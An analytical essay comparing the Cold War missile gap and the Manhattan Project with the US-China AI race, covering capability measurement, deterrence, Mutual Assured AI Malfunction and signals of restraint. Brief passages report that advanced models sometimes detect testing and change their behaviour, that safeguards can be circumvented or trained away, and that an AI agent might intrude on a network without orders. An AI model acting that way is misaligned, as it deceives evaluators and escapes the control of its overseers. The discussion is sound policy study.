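In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. Within weeks it used the same type of rocket, the SS-6, to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Many Americans came to believe in a "missile gap", a large and growing Soviet lead in ICBMs.

The table compares American estimates of Soviet ICBM launchers with the number analysts later settled on. Most of the figures come from Parkinson and Potter's *Closing the Missile Gap*, a CIA history. The last estimate is *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), which the State Department has published.

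| Date of estimate | Launchers in 1961 | Launchers in mid-1963 | Air Force figure for mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 140–200 | 350–450 | 640 |
| August 1960 | Little changed | 400 | 700 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | 150–300 | 550 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 | 75–125 | About 250 |
| *Later count* | *4* | *91* | |

Even the low end of the February 1960 range for Soviet missiles in mid-1961 was 35 times too high. A December 1957 estimate had allowed for 500 by then.

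Although a count of launchers measures capability, the American overestimate of Soviet launchers came from a wrong belief about Soviet plans. The agencies were roughly right about what Soviet engineers could build. The SS-6 was powerful and reliable, but it was also enormous and ran on very cold fuel that couldn't stay in the rocket for long. In about 1958 Soviet leaders apparently decided to deploy only a few and wait for a smaller successor, and the Americans missed that decision. A talking paper from November 1968, in the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), attributes the overestimates to an expectation that the Soviets would deploy missiles much faster than their leaders had probably authorised.

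Beliefs about Soviet aims also affected the forecasts directly. The head of Air Force intelligence, James Walsh, thought Moscow wanted decisive military superiority and gave the highest forecasts. Most of the other agencies thought it wanted enough missiles to deter an attack or to strike first if war seemed imminent, and gave lower ones. The CIA analyst Roland Inlow reported that the February 1960 estimate was controversial mainly because the agencies couldn't agree on the Soviet goal. The agencies also had budgets to protect, and the August 1960 estimate carried 36 dissenting footnotes, which Parkinson and Potter say supported the short-term interests of the individual services.

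In 1959 the US defence secretary testified that the Soviet Union could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States. In January 1960 his successor, Thomas Gates, said there was no gap, because the intelligence agencies now considered what the Soviets intended to do instead of what they could do. Senators noticed the change in method and suspected it had been made for convenience. The new method was better, since a country seldom builds everything it could, but the agencies had little evidence of Soviet intentions.

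A panel of missile experts had expected 20 to 30 new Soviet ICBM tests between November 1958 and July 1959. When it met in August, it learned of only 15 and correctly concluded that the Soviet Union was not running a crash programme. By April 1960, analysts had examined about 95 suspected launch sites and confirmed only one, the test range. The estimators still decided that missiles might have been deployed despite the lack of firm evidence.

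Whether that was reasonable depends on how easily a large programme could have escaped notice. Suppose an analyst puts the chance of a large programme at 80 per cent, and a small one would go unseen 90 per cent of the time. Finding nothing should lower the analyst's estimate to 57 per cent if a large programme would go unseen 30 per cent of the time, but only to 78 per cent if it would go unseen 80 per cent of the time. American spy planes had left much of the country unphotographed, which favours the second calculation. But Inlow reckoned that a programme on the predicted scale would need up to 500,000 construction workers, who would have been hard to hide.

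Khrushchev's boasts strengthened the American belief in a missile gap. In February 1959 he announced that the Soviet Union had organised mass production of ICBMs, and a CIA paper that June accepted this as fact. US intelligence corrected the error in 1961, using satellite photographs, tests of new missiles, and information from Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, who called the gap a hoax.

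Governments don't always exaggerate a rival's strength. Wohlstetter (1974) argued that American forecasters expected a missile gap for about three years but underestimated Soviet deployments for far longer.

### What the United States bought

John F. Kennedy had campaigned on the missile gap, and his administration bought missiles before the intelligence agencies had corrected their figures. On 30 January 1961 he ordered faster production of Polaris, a submarine-launched missile. On 28 March he announced a second acceleration, to 29 submarines and 464 missiles, according to *Promise and Power*, Shapley's biography of Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara. A budget paper in the State Department's records lists about $2.0 billion in proposed additions to the $41.8 billion Eisenhower had planned for the 1962 financial year. About $1.2 billion of the additions was for procurement of all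 kinds.

The Air Force Historical Foundation records that Kennedy's March message also asked Congress to cut two squadrons of Titan missiles, replace three planned mobile Minuteman squadrons with three in underground silos, and keep half the strategic bombers on ground alert. These choices make more sense as protection against a surprise attack than as an attempt to match Soviet numbers, which would have given Kennedy little reason to cut Titans.

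The American build-up continued after the September 1961 estimate no longer showed a missile gap. By early 1965, Time reported, the United States had more than 850 land-based ICBMs and more than 300 Polaris missiles, and its ready-to-fire nuclear power had tripled in four years.

In a 1967 speech that the history site Weapons and Warfare summarises, McNamara explained why the programme continued after estimates of the Soviet missile force had fallen sharply. He said that the Soviet Union had few intercontinental missiles when he took office but had the technology and industry to build many more, and that the United States, unsure of Soviet intentions, had built Minuteman and Polaris as insurance. McNamara was defending his own decisions, though, and large weapons programmes also acquire suppliers and political supporters who want them to continue.

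The false estimates probably hastened the build-up more than they caused it. Before Kennedy's election, Time's *Defense* pages had already described Polaris and Minuteman as the planned main missile force for the mid-1960s. Kennedy was also not simply misled. Eisenhower told Congress in January 1961 that the missile gap showed "every sign" of being a fiction, and Day, in *Of myths and missiles*, rejects the story that Kennedy was left uninformed until he became president. Although the United States built more missiles, Wohlstetter says that its strategic spending fell steeply over the long run from its high level of 1956–61.

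An earlier National Intelligence Estimate, published by the State Department, had warned that Soviet plans beyond 1961 would depend substantially on American retaliatory forces. An American build-up against a Soviet lead that didn't exist could therefore help cause a real Soviet build-up, as in Jervis's spiral model.

### The race against a German bomb

Two chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938. The physicist Leo Szilard, who had fled Germany, feared that the Nazis would turn it into a weapon. He urged other physicists to keep their fission research secret, and in 1939 he helped write the letter in which Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that an atomic bomb might be possible. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reports a historical study that found Szilard's efforts had limited or ambiguous success.

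The Allies' fear of a German bomb was reasonable. Germany had excellent physicists, including Werner Heisenberg, a strong chemical industry, and the uranium mines of occupied Czechoslovakia. The Allies knew about these advantages but not how badly the German government wanted a bomb. In 1942 German officials concluded that a bomb was unlikely to be ready in time to affect the war. They kept the research small, and it never produced a working reactor. The Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the bomb, cost about $2 billion.

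The Allies' largest error was therefore about German commitment. They also misjudged German capability. German physicists had made technical mistakes that the Allies didn't know about, and bombing and shortages would have hampered a larger effort. Commitment and capability are hard to separate, since a government that thinks a weapon is years away has less reason to fund it.

The Allies may still have been right to race. Suppose a German monopoly on the bomb would have done the Allies 1,000 units of harm, an Allied bomb would have halved that harm by deterring Germany from using its own, and the project took resources worth 10 units. The project was then worthwhile if the chance of a German bomb was above 2 per cent, and nobody in 1942 could responsibly have put it lower.

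That reason for racing disappeared before the bomb was ready. In November 1944 an Allied scientific intelligence mission captured papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near a weapon. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had joined the project because he feared a German bomb, left at the end of the year. As with the missile gap, correcting the belief that had justified the race did not end it. Almost all of Rotblat's colleagues stayed, and the first test took place on 16 July 1945, more than two months after Germany's surrender. By then the United States had other reasons to finish, including the war with Japan, influence over the Soviet Union, and the money and effort already spent.

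The Soviet Union was also a rival, and although the Manhattan Project's leaders weren't racing it, Soviet spies got through the project's security. Hatz describes one scholar's conclusion that even secrecy on the scale of Los Alamos, the project's main weapons laboratory, would leave competing AI teams close behind. If so, a developer that races to gain time for safety work may gain less time than it expects.

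### How the United States and China see each other

American officials and companies have often described AI as a race with China. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes this recommendation and an August 2026 statement by Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, favouring "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals."

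The United States has also acted on the idea by restricting exports to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them since October 2022. The race has also become a domestic argument against regulation. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules, but it did not become law. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, says the moratorium's supporters warned that the country would otherwise lose to China. He calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to stay ahead.

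*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a more extreme view, the "dominance doctrine", which makes the contest seem impossible to leave. Its supporters expect AI to eventually take over AI research, so that even a small lead grows until no one can catch up. They expect the leader will then be able to disarm everyone else easily. Under the stand-firm rule, someone who believes this should race almost regardless of what China intends.

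In 2017 the Chinese government set a goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Beijing regards the American chip controls as an attempt to hold back its development, and has responded by supporting domestic chip makers. These policies show that China wants to compete and avoid depending on American suppliers, but not that it is rushing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person.

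### Whether China is racing

In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues quote him and agree that China's public statements and behavior don't obviously suggest it is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They also don't yet see the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race.

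They suspect that some Americans believe the story and others exaggerate it. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which know more than the public and may gain from lighter regulation. The Air Force was in a similar position in 1960, when it had a list of suspected missile sites and much to gain from a large Soviet threat. Claims from people with a motive to exaggerate may still be true, but the motive is a good reason to ask for evidence from sources that wouldn't benefit.

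Even Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose 2024 essays urged the United States to race, was warning about a future Chinese effort. Amadori and colleagues quote him writing of what would happen "if and when" the Chinese Communist Party mobilised for AGI. American policy based on his argument would respond to what China could do, much as McNamara's missile buildup responded to what Soviet factories could produce.

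Some evidence from China counts against Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument. Amadori and colleagues note that Alibaba's chief executive has called AGI the company's primary objective, and NBC News reported in October 2025 that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence. Public restraint is also weak evidence about secret plans. China hid 300,000 soldiers from American aircraft in 1950, and a government that expected to benefit from surprise would have reason to play down its AI programme too. China's published plans might therefore be misleading, although large data centres are harder to hide than soldiers.

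Part of the disagreement is over what counts as racing. Hatz finds that scholars tend not to call AI competition as a whole an arms race, because AI is a general-purpose technology, though they accept that there could be one in military AI. China could be competing hard to sell AI services and equip its army while making no special effort to reach superintelligence first. Public evidence gives little support to the claim that China is already racing to superintelligence, or to any confident claim that it won't start.

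Despite its rhetoric, the American government has repeatedly loosened its chip controls, for example by letting Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chip to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues see this as a sign that the United States hasn't consistently adopted a racing posture either. They warn that China might still feel compelled to race if the story of a race takes hold.

### Why AI is harder to count than missiles

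Satellites settled the missile gap because missile launchers are large and stay in one place. Rendall and colleagues observe that AI, unlike planes or missiles, "escapes easy counting", and that assessments of its capabilities are imprecise and often wrong. Two governments could therefore study the same evidence and each conclude that it was ahead.

A widely cited comparison shows the difficulty. Abiri reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9 to 2 per cent. The figures come from Stanford University's AI Index, which compared the countries' best models between January 2024 and February 2025 on a website where users vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. The site turns the votes into ratings like those used in chess. At the rating levels of these models, a 9 per cent gap means that users prefer the higher-rated model in roughly two-thirds of comparisons,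 while a 2 per cent gap means that they prefer it only slightly more than half the time.

The gap did narrow, but the percentages depend partly on where the rating scale starts. Ratings of 1,370 and 1,347 differ by 1.7 per cent. Adding 1,000 to every rating would cut the difference to 1 per cent without changing any predicted vote. The votes also reflect which answers people like, which is only loosely related to a model's ability to do AI research or find software flaws. Both countries have released several generations of models since February 2025, so the comparison can't give the gap in late 2026.

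Computing power measures what a country could do with its chips, and countries use them differently. It looks easier to count because chips and power stations are physical, but a count can mislead. Suppose country A has five times as many chips as B but uses 20 per cent of them to develop its most advanced models, while B uses 60 per cent and gets 1.5 times as much out of each chip through better methods. If B's stock of chips is 1, A's effective effort is 5 × 0.2 = 1.0 and B's is 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9. A count of chips would show a fivefold lead, but A's lead in effective effort is about 11 per cent. Photographs of data centres can't show how much of the computing goes to research and how much to serving customers.

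Public tests also miss models that developers have not released. Suppose American companies release models six months after finishing them, Chinese companies release theirs after one month, and Chinese releases match American ones four months later. The real lag is then 4 + 6 − 1 = 9 months, more than double the visible one. If Chinese companies held their models back longer than American companies did, the visible lag would overstate the real one.

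Tests can be misleading even when evaluators have access to the model. Rendall and colleagues note that the most advanced systems can often tell when someone is testing them and sometimes change their behaviour. A low score may therefore reflect a poor test or an uncooperative model.

Openly released models raise a further problem, because anyone with suitable hardware can run them. If a Chinese company publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), American companies can build on the model the same day. The release shows what Chinese developers have achieved, but it adds to American capability as well as Chinese.

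### DeepSeek

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model trained to reason through problems before answering, with downloadable weights. R1 scored close to OpenAI's o1 on several mathematics and programming tests. DeepSeek had reported an unusually low training cost for the model R1 was built on, despite American chip controls. A week later the shares of American chip makers fell sharply, and President Trump called the release a wake-up call for American industry.

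If American policy was reacting to measured capability, it should have changed to suit a smaller lead. If it was reacting to Chinese determination, officials should have learned something new about what China was willing to do. If it was reacting to neither, officials should have kept making the arguments they made before January.

R1 clearly changed many people's view of Chinese capability. They were surprised less by the model's scores than by how soon and how cheaply a Chinese company had reached them. But Stanford's comparison had measured a gap closing over thirteen months, so someone who followed the measurements would have had reason to be less shocked in January 2025 than stock investors were.

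The release was weaker evidence of Chinese determination. DeepSeek was a private company that had grown out of an investment fund, and a good model from such a company shows little about how much risk the Chinese government would accept. OpenAI did make a claim about Chinese resolve that March, when it warned the White House in a submission of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030" (quoted in Abiri). But 2030 was the target date in China's 2017 plan, so the evidence for the claim was almost eight years old.

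The deregulation was under way before the alarm over DeepSeek began. Trump revoked his predecessor's main AI order on the day DeepSeek released R1, and on 23 January he signed another that presented existing AI policies as obstacles to American leadership. Investors didn't panic until 27 January. Vice President JD Vance was defending an existing policy when he warned a summit in Paris on 11 February that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry.

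After DeepSeek released R1, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, repeated an argument he had made three months before the release. *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* argued for keeping advanced chips from China because a temporary lead could be "parlayed into a durable advantage". In an October 2024 essay, he had already written that democracies might "parlay their AI superiority into a durable advantage". Amadori and colleagues quote both passages.

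Opponents of the controls also cited DeepSeek, as proof that the restrictions had failed. Since both sides took it as confirming what they already thought, it probably didn't form their opinions. The later approval of H200 sales doesn't fit a simple reaction to capability or resolve either, since a government alarmed by a closing gap or a more determined rival would probably tighten its controls.

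DeepSeek mostly strengthened arguments that Americans were already making, by changing what they believed about Chinese capability. They learned little from it about Chinese resolve. The timing doesn't rule out a slower effect, since officials who already wanted to deregulate may have found it easier to persuade others after January.

### Racing from in front

In September 2026, leading AI executives were calling for a slower pace, and Trump played down their calls. Rendall and colleagues quote him as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and "We are leading China, and all others, and will continue to do so."

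In 1960 the case for building more missiles was that the United States was falling behind. Trump argued for speed while claiming to be ahead, so a perceived gap can't have been his reason. His first slogan is about stakes, and his words didn't describe Chinese intentions. If the winner takes everything, the country in front has as much to lose by slowing down as the country behind, and a better count of Chinese chips or a better understanding of Chinese aims would do little to change the case for speed.

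A belief about the rival still matters to anyone who doubts that the prize is so large or that only one country can have it. Rendall and colleagues doubt that even the winner would be safe, since a country that neglected safety to finish first could lose control of the AI it had built. For a government that accepts this, it matters whether China is actually racing, because the government would have more time to work on safety if China were being careful.

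## Threats and assurances between states over advanced AI

A government that fears a rival's AI programme can try to outpace it, and can also threaten to damage it unless the rival holds back. The rival then has to judge whether the threat is serious and what will happen if it complies.

### Why a threat needs a promise

Schelling observed that "one more step and I shoot" can deter only someone who believes he will be safe if he stops. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, argue that most scholars have neglected this need for assurance. This neglect mattered little during the Cold War, because neither superpower could easily attack the other after it had complied. A state far stronger than its target has no such obvious reason to hold back after the target complies.

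The stand-firm rule leaves this problem out, because it treats yielding as safe. To include it, let t be the target's estimate of the chance of punishment if it defies a demand, and a its estimate of the chance of the same punishment if it complies. If punishment costs H and giving way costs D, defying costs tH on average and complying costs D + aH. The target should comply when

D + aH < tH, which rearranges to t − a > D/H.

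A threat therefore works only if complying makes punishment sufficiently less likely. If the target would lose 10 by complying (D) and 50 by being punished (H), complying has to lower the probability of punishment by more than 0.2. A target that puts this probability at 0.6 if it defies the threat (t) and 0.2 if it complies (a) should comply. If the threatener becomes much stronger, t might rise to 0.9 and a to 0.8. The threat is then more credible, but the target should defy it because complying lowers the probability of punishment by only 0.1.

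Cebul and colleagues expect a state that would probably win a war to be more willing both to carry out its threat and to come back with another demand. They argue that this helps explain why the United States so often fails to coerce weaker countries. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, for instance, the United States refused to promise that Saddam Hussein could stay in power if he gave up forbidden weapons. They also cite Thomas Christensen's study of Mao's telegrams from 1950. Once American troops had crossed into North Korea, Mao concluded that the United States was bent on aggression and dismissed its later promises of restraint.

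Muammar Gaddafi dismantled Libya's nuclear programme after the United States had promised him, at his request, that it would not try to bring down his government. In 2011 the United States joined a military intervention against him, and any government that receives a similar promise now has that example to consider.

A strong state can compensate by building a reputation for restraint, a record of keeping its agreements and not demanding more from states that have complied. Cebul and colleagues tested this on 1,028 Americans in March 2018. Respondents read that China was demanding that the United States recognize its claim to the Diaoyu (Senkaku) Islands, which Japan administers, and threatening to challenge American forces nearby. The researchers varied which country had military superiority in the region and whether China had kept an earlier territorial deal with Vietnam or pressed Vietnam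 for more.

| Change in the scenario | Credibility of China's threat (0–4) | Credibility of its assurance (0–4) | Willingness to resist (four-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, not the United States, is militarily superior | 0.40 higher | 0.18 lower | 0.18 lower |
| China kept its deal with Vietnam | No detectable change | 0.34 higher | 0.29 lower |

Power strengthened the threat more than it weakened the assurance, so on balance it made respondents more willing to give way. Cebul and colleagues warn that this may not hold elsewhere. The typical respondent thought there was about an even chance that China would carry out its threat, which left plenty of room for power to make the threat more believable. When a threat is already almost certain to be carried out, extra power can do little except weaken the assurance.

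One kept agreement reduced resistance about as much as regional military superiority did. The comparison depends on how the researchers wrote the two versions, but it shows that beliefs about a rival's intentions can matter a good deal, including the belief that the rival intends to stop. The experiment didn't vary China's reputation for *resolve*, so it doesn't directly support the idea that looking resolute weakens an assurance. That idea more closely resembles Max Abrahms's argument that terrorists' extreme violence makes people believe their threats but not their promises to stop.

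### Why reassuring a rival is harder than threatening it

In a dispute over territory, a state usually gains by seeming to want the territory more than it does. A state that wants to reassure a rival has to seem less demanding, but a demanding state has good reason to act the same way. *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder, 2026) gives three reasons why reassurance is harder.

A rising state with hostile aims does best to behave well while it is weak, because open hostility could provoke others into stopping its rise. A rising state's good behaviour is therefore poor evidence of what it will do once it is stronger. American observers faced this problem with China in the early 2000s, when a hostile China and a friendly one would both have cooperated. A rising state's show of resolve is easier to believe, because a state that is willing to fight now will be more willing once it is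 stronger, while an unwilling one would do better to back down and wait.

Honest reassurance also tends to require sacrifice. A resolute state loses nothing by staking its reputation on a threat, because it means to carry the threat out. A peaceful state that cuts its forces becomes more vulnerable to everyone, including third countries. It also can't rely on its voters to hold it to its word. Yoder cites experiments in which the public punished leaders less for breaking assurances than for breaking threats, or didn't punish broken assurances at all. A 2025 survey experiment by Takei produced more encouraging results for assurances, so the question isn't settled.

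The third difficulty is working out why a rival acts as it does. China could be pushing into the South China Sea for natural resources, national pride, regional military power or control of shipping. Resources and pride would worry Washington much less than military power and control of shipping, so China has reason to stress the first two whatever its real motive. In a pure contest of wills, states tend to be franker about their priorities. In the 1960s the United States admitted that it would back down over Czechoslovakia, which made its commitment to Berlin more believable.

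All three problems are severe for AI. The leaders in AI may expect their power to grow very quickly, slowing down hurts them commercially even if they mean no harm, and the same data centre can be used for online shopping, military work or an attempt to build superintelligence. Yoder compares the mechanisms that scholars have described and doesn't count how often each succeeds. He thinks reassurance remains possible under some conditions, so the argument is about relative difficulty.

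### Deterring an AI project by threatening to sabotage it

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, apply deterrence to AI development. If one state tries to dominate others through superintelligence, its rivals sabotage the project. They might start with covert cyberattacks on its training runs and escalate to missile strikes on its data centres. Each state knows this, so none should try. The three call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, and argue that the leading AI powers are already in this position.

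The proposal works only if each state notices a rival's bid in time. It relies on espionage and on the size of the data centres that train leading models. But the decisive advance could be a better method known to a few dozen people, which photographs of a data centre would not reveal. Supporters can reply that a state needs only strong suspicion, not proof, but acting on suspicion makes false alarms a serious problem. Suppose a rival has a 5 per cent chance of making a bid in any year, and an intelligence service would detect 80 per cent of real bids but also raise the alarm in 10 per cent of years without one. About 70 per cent of its alarms would then be false, and each false alarm could lead to an attack on a state that was complying.

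The project also has to be vulnerable. Data centres need chips, cooling and large amounts of power, all of which an enemy can attack. But copies of a partly trained model are much easier to protect, and a developer that keeps them in several places could restart elsewhere after losing some weeks of work. A saboteur can still strike repeatedly and destroy chips that take years to replace, but this would require more violent attacks. If advanced AI improved the leader's cyberdefences, the milder attacks might stop working when they mattered most.

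Third, the threatener must really be prepared to act. Bombing a nuclear power's data centres could start a nuclear war, and each step in AI progress may look too small to justify that risk. Covert sabotage avoids some of that danger, but it will not deter a developer that blames its own software for a failed training run. A government that feared for its survival might still attack openly, and its threat would be believable if its rival knew how frightened it was. The scheme therefore depends heavily on perceived resolve. If Beijing doesn't expect superintelligence to be decisive, or Washington thinks it doesn't, a Chinese threat of war to prevent it will do little to deter Washington.

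Finally, the scheme depends on rewarding restraint. A state that halts its project has to believe that its rival won't sabotage its ordinary AI industry anyway, or use the pause to build artificial superintelligence (ASI) itself. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025, quoted in Patell and Guest's 2026 *Demonstrating Restraint*) claim that "states cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI against them". This seems to undermine the assurance, but a state that complies doesn't have to rely on its rival's goodwill, because under *mutual* sabotage it can still damage the rival's project.

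That reply makes the assurance only as good as the weaker side's ability to retaliate. Suppose the United States had a 90% chance of crippling a Chinese project, but China had only a 20% chance of crippling an American one. China would have good reason to take the American threat seriously but little reason to believe it would be safe after giving way. A balance of capability would then matter more than either government's stated intentions.

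Scholars disagree widely about how likely such attacks are. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks et al. at the high end of estimates of preventive conflict and Burdette et al. at the low end. No state has fought a war to stop another's AI project, so these estimates rest mostly on reasoning and on analogies with nuclear weapons.

### How a leading state could show restraint

Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince a rival that it would not use a decisive strategic advantage in AI to threaten the rival's survival. They use the term for AI so powerful that it could overcome every rival, including any nuclear deterrent. They doubt that such an advantage is possible, but a rival that believed the United States was about to acquire one might attack first.

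The rival's decision depends on three estimates: the chance that such an advantage is possible, the chance that the United States will get it, and the chance that the United States would then use it to destroy the rival's independence. Suppose the rival puts the first two at 0.5 each, values losing its independence at −1,000 and values a preventive war at −100. It should attack only if it puts the third estimate above 0.4, the point at which the expected loss from not attacking (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 1,000 = 100) equals the loss from war. If it were certain of the first two, the threshold would fall to 0.1.

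This explains why Patell and Guest think partial reassurance could be enough in practice, though it would probably fail against a rival that was certain the worst would happen. Every sign that American AI is getting stronger raises the first two estimates, so the United States has to be more convincing about the third just to keep the rival from attacking.

A promise of restraint is hard to make convincing for two reasons. The *power shift problem* is that a promise made now has to hold after the United States has become far stronger. Sanctions, lost allies or large fines that would deter it today might hardly matter to it then. The *type shift problem* is that the government's intentions may change. Suppose a rival is 90 per cent sure that the present American government is restrained, but thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a restrained government will be replaced or corrupted by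 its new power. For the rival, the chance that the United States will still be restrained when it matters is 0.9 × 0.7, or 63 per cent. Even if the rival were certain that the present government is restrained, that chance would rise only to 70 per cent.

The earlier separation condition shows why money alone can't make a promise of restraint credible. Suppose the leading state would lose 50 in a preventive war, and an aggressive leader would gain 100 by crushing its rival, while a restrained one would gain nothing. The restrained leader would pay up to 50 to be believed. The aggressive leader would pay up to 150, because being believed would spare it the war and let it crush the rival later. The aggressive leader would match any amount the restrained one was willing to pay, so the rival can't use spending to tell them apart.

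If the penalty for breaking the promise is larger than 100, even an aggressive leader does better by keeping its word, so the rival no longer needs to know which kind of leader it faces. But it is hard to find a penalty that large that will still hurt the leader after it has gained its advantage.

The table gives one measure for each of Quek's four mechanisms and one for what Patell and Guest call a *foreclosure guarantee*, which removes the option of attacking. The measure for instalment costs comes from *Decoding Intentions* (2023), in which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied the four mechanisms to AI. The other four measures come from Patell and Guest.

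| Type of commitment | Measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | A law that makes the president consult Congress before a first strike | Loopholes, and voters who may not object to a successful attack |
| Sunk costs | Paying for research on making AI systems obey published rules | Developers want this anyway, and an aggressive state would pay too |
| Instalment costs | Verifying AI systems and accounting for chips year after year | An aggressive state would continue only until it had its advantage |
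| Reducible costs | Keeping AI chips in a country that could seize them | The chips may be worth too little, or the owner may take them back by force |
| Foreclosure guarantee | Weapons that can fire only after an enemy attacks | The rival has to be sure that no other weapons exist |

A war powers bill introduced in 2014 covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or were expected to last, more than a week. An AI-enabled strike might fall outside those terms because it could last only an afternoon and involve no soldiers. Covert action is even harder for Congress to supervise, because exceptions in the reporting rules could leave most members uninformed indefinitely.

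Verification, in the third row, may be more useful than its position in the table suggests. An aggressive state could also accept inspections, so accepting them is weak evidence of peaceful intentions. But inspectors who can account for a country's chips give a rival information that doesn't depend on trusting anyone's motives, and they could uncover a secret project sooner.

Keeping chips abroad is the most practical of the collateral schemes. The United States could keep using them remotely, so it would not need to set a date for their return. A fixed date would be dangerous because an aggressive state could wait for it and attack the next day. The host could destroy the chips if it noticed an attack, so an attacker would have to strike the host and the rival at the same time. The power shift problem remains, because collateral worth 1 per cent of national income today would be worth 0.1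 per cent if the economy grew tenfold. Patell and Guest suggest raising the deposit as the economy grows or, more speculatively, depositing things that AI can't make more abundant, such as prized historical artefacts.

Foreclosure guarantees would be the most reassuring if they worked. A weapon limited to defence, which Patell and Guest call an active shield, would need to recognise an attack reliably even when its owner was trying to fool it into firing first. A simpler lock that disables a missile once it enters a certain country's airspace would only need to determine the missile's location. Either device would have to cover a large part of the arsenal, since a state with enough unrestricted weapons could attack with those instead.

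Developers could also train AI systems to refuse to help attack another country's sovereignty. But users can still get models to do things that their developers meant to prevent, and anyone with access to a model's weights can cheaply undo much of its training. A model that refused to design a weapon might still help with general research that led to one, or help to build a successor that didn't refuse. Making the refusal permanent across generations of models would also make it harder to correct a model with faulty goals. On present evidence, engineers are least able to provide the strongest guarantee.

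Patell and Guest admit that their more speculative measures go far beyond what the US government would consider today. They argue that restraint would serve American interests by making a preventive war less likely, and note that the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than victory during the Cold War. Their model is meant to cover one leader and one frightened rival, not the whole AI race, and does not address what each should do if both are trying to build the same thing.

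### How audiences misread signals about AI

CSET gives AI examples of all four mechanisms. Governments can tie their hands by publicly promising to test models, sink costs by spending on testing facilities or a licensing system, and take on instalment costs by paying for verification over time. They can also incur reducible costs, for example by investing in interpretable models.

That last example shows that a good policy can be a weak assurance. Interpretable models are useful to a cautious government, but also to an aggressive one that wants its weapons to work. To signal restraint, an investment would have to be useful only if the state held back, just as an evacuation is useful only if there is a war.

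Some signals reach audiences the sender didn't have in mind. When American officials promote "democratic AI", built around human rights and privacy, they may reassure allies who share those values. CSET warns that they may also alienate partners who don't, and expose the United States to charges of hypocrisy. Governments may also look for signals where none was intended, as when a foreign ministry searches for a strategic message in a model that a company released to win customers.

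Foreign governments may also treat a company's work as the state's. Patell and Guest quote a study which found that Chinese military researchers consistently linked Google DeepMind's abilities to American state power. A sincere American promise could therefore fail to reassure a rival if a private developer seemed to be doing the opposite. To address this, CSET recommends consistent messages from officials and companies, and exercises with rivals to help each side learn how the other interprets its actions.

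Even a gesture of restraint can alarm a rival. Patell and Guest note that if the Pentagon rewrote its rules on autonomous weapons to rule out AI-enabled first strikes, a rival might conclude that the Pentagon had new weapons to regulate. Disclosing details about a model to reassure a rival could also help the rival copy the model or find its weak points.

Poor signalling can also affect safety when nobody is threatening war. In *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, Brundage expects that without credible ways to show that AI work is unthreatening, developers will cut more corners on safety for fear of being exploited or outcompeted. This fits the earlier example of two actors who would both prefer to be careful. He presents it as a forecast rather than a measured effect.

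### The US-China dialogue of September 2026

After a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced on 25 September 2026 that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). In its statement the next day, China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (Express Tribune, *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*, 2026). The United States said both sides had agreed to the term "super intelligence", while China said only that it valued the United States' use of it. As of early October, the next exchange was due by November.

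The plan to hold talks is a weak costly signal from both sides. Talks mainly take up diplomats' time, and a government planning to race would gladly spend that time to keep its rival calm. The two leaders did tie their hands slightly by announcing the plan publicly, since either would look unreliable if he abandoned it within weeks. But they could keep meeting without slowing AI development, and the reported terms did not open any data centre or model to inspection. Trump also still insisted publicly that the United States would stay ahead.

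The incident channel could be useful without being a costly signal. CSET points to the direct line between Washington and Moscow set up after the Cuban missile crisis, which let the United States send messages when it needed to. AI makes such a line more valuable because an accident can resemble sabotage. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese network without orders, Beijing would have to decide quickly whether it was under attack. In Payne's simulated crises, the models treated unexplained accidents as deliberate moves.

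A state may not be able to defuse an incident by explaining that its AI system made an error. Just Security's *The Path to War is Paved with Obscure Intentions* mentions research suggesting that security experts may be less forgiving of an error by an AI-directed system than of a human one, partly because they want to punish a rival for delegating lethal decisions to AI. A government that receives an apology would also have to consider that a saboteur would send the same one.

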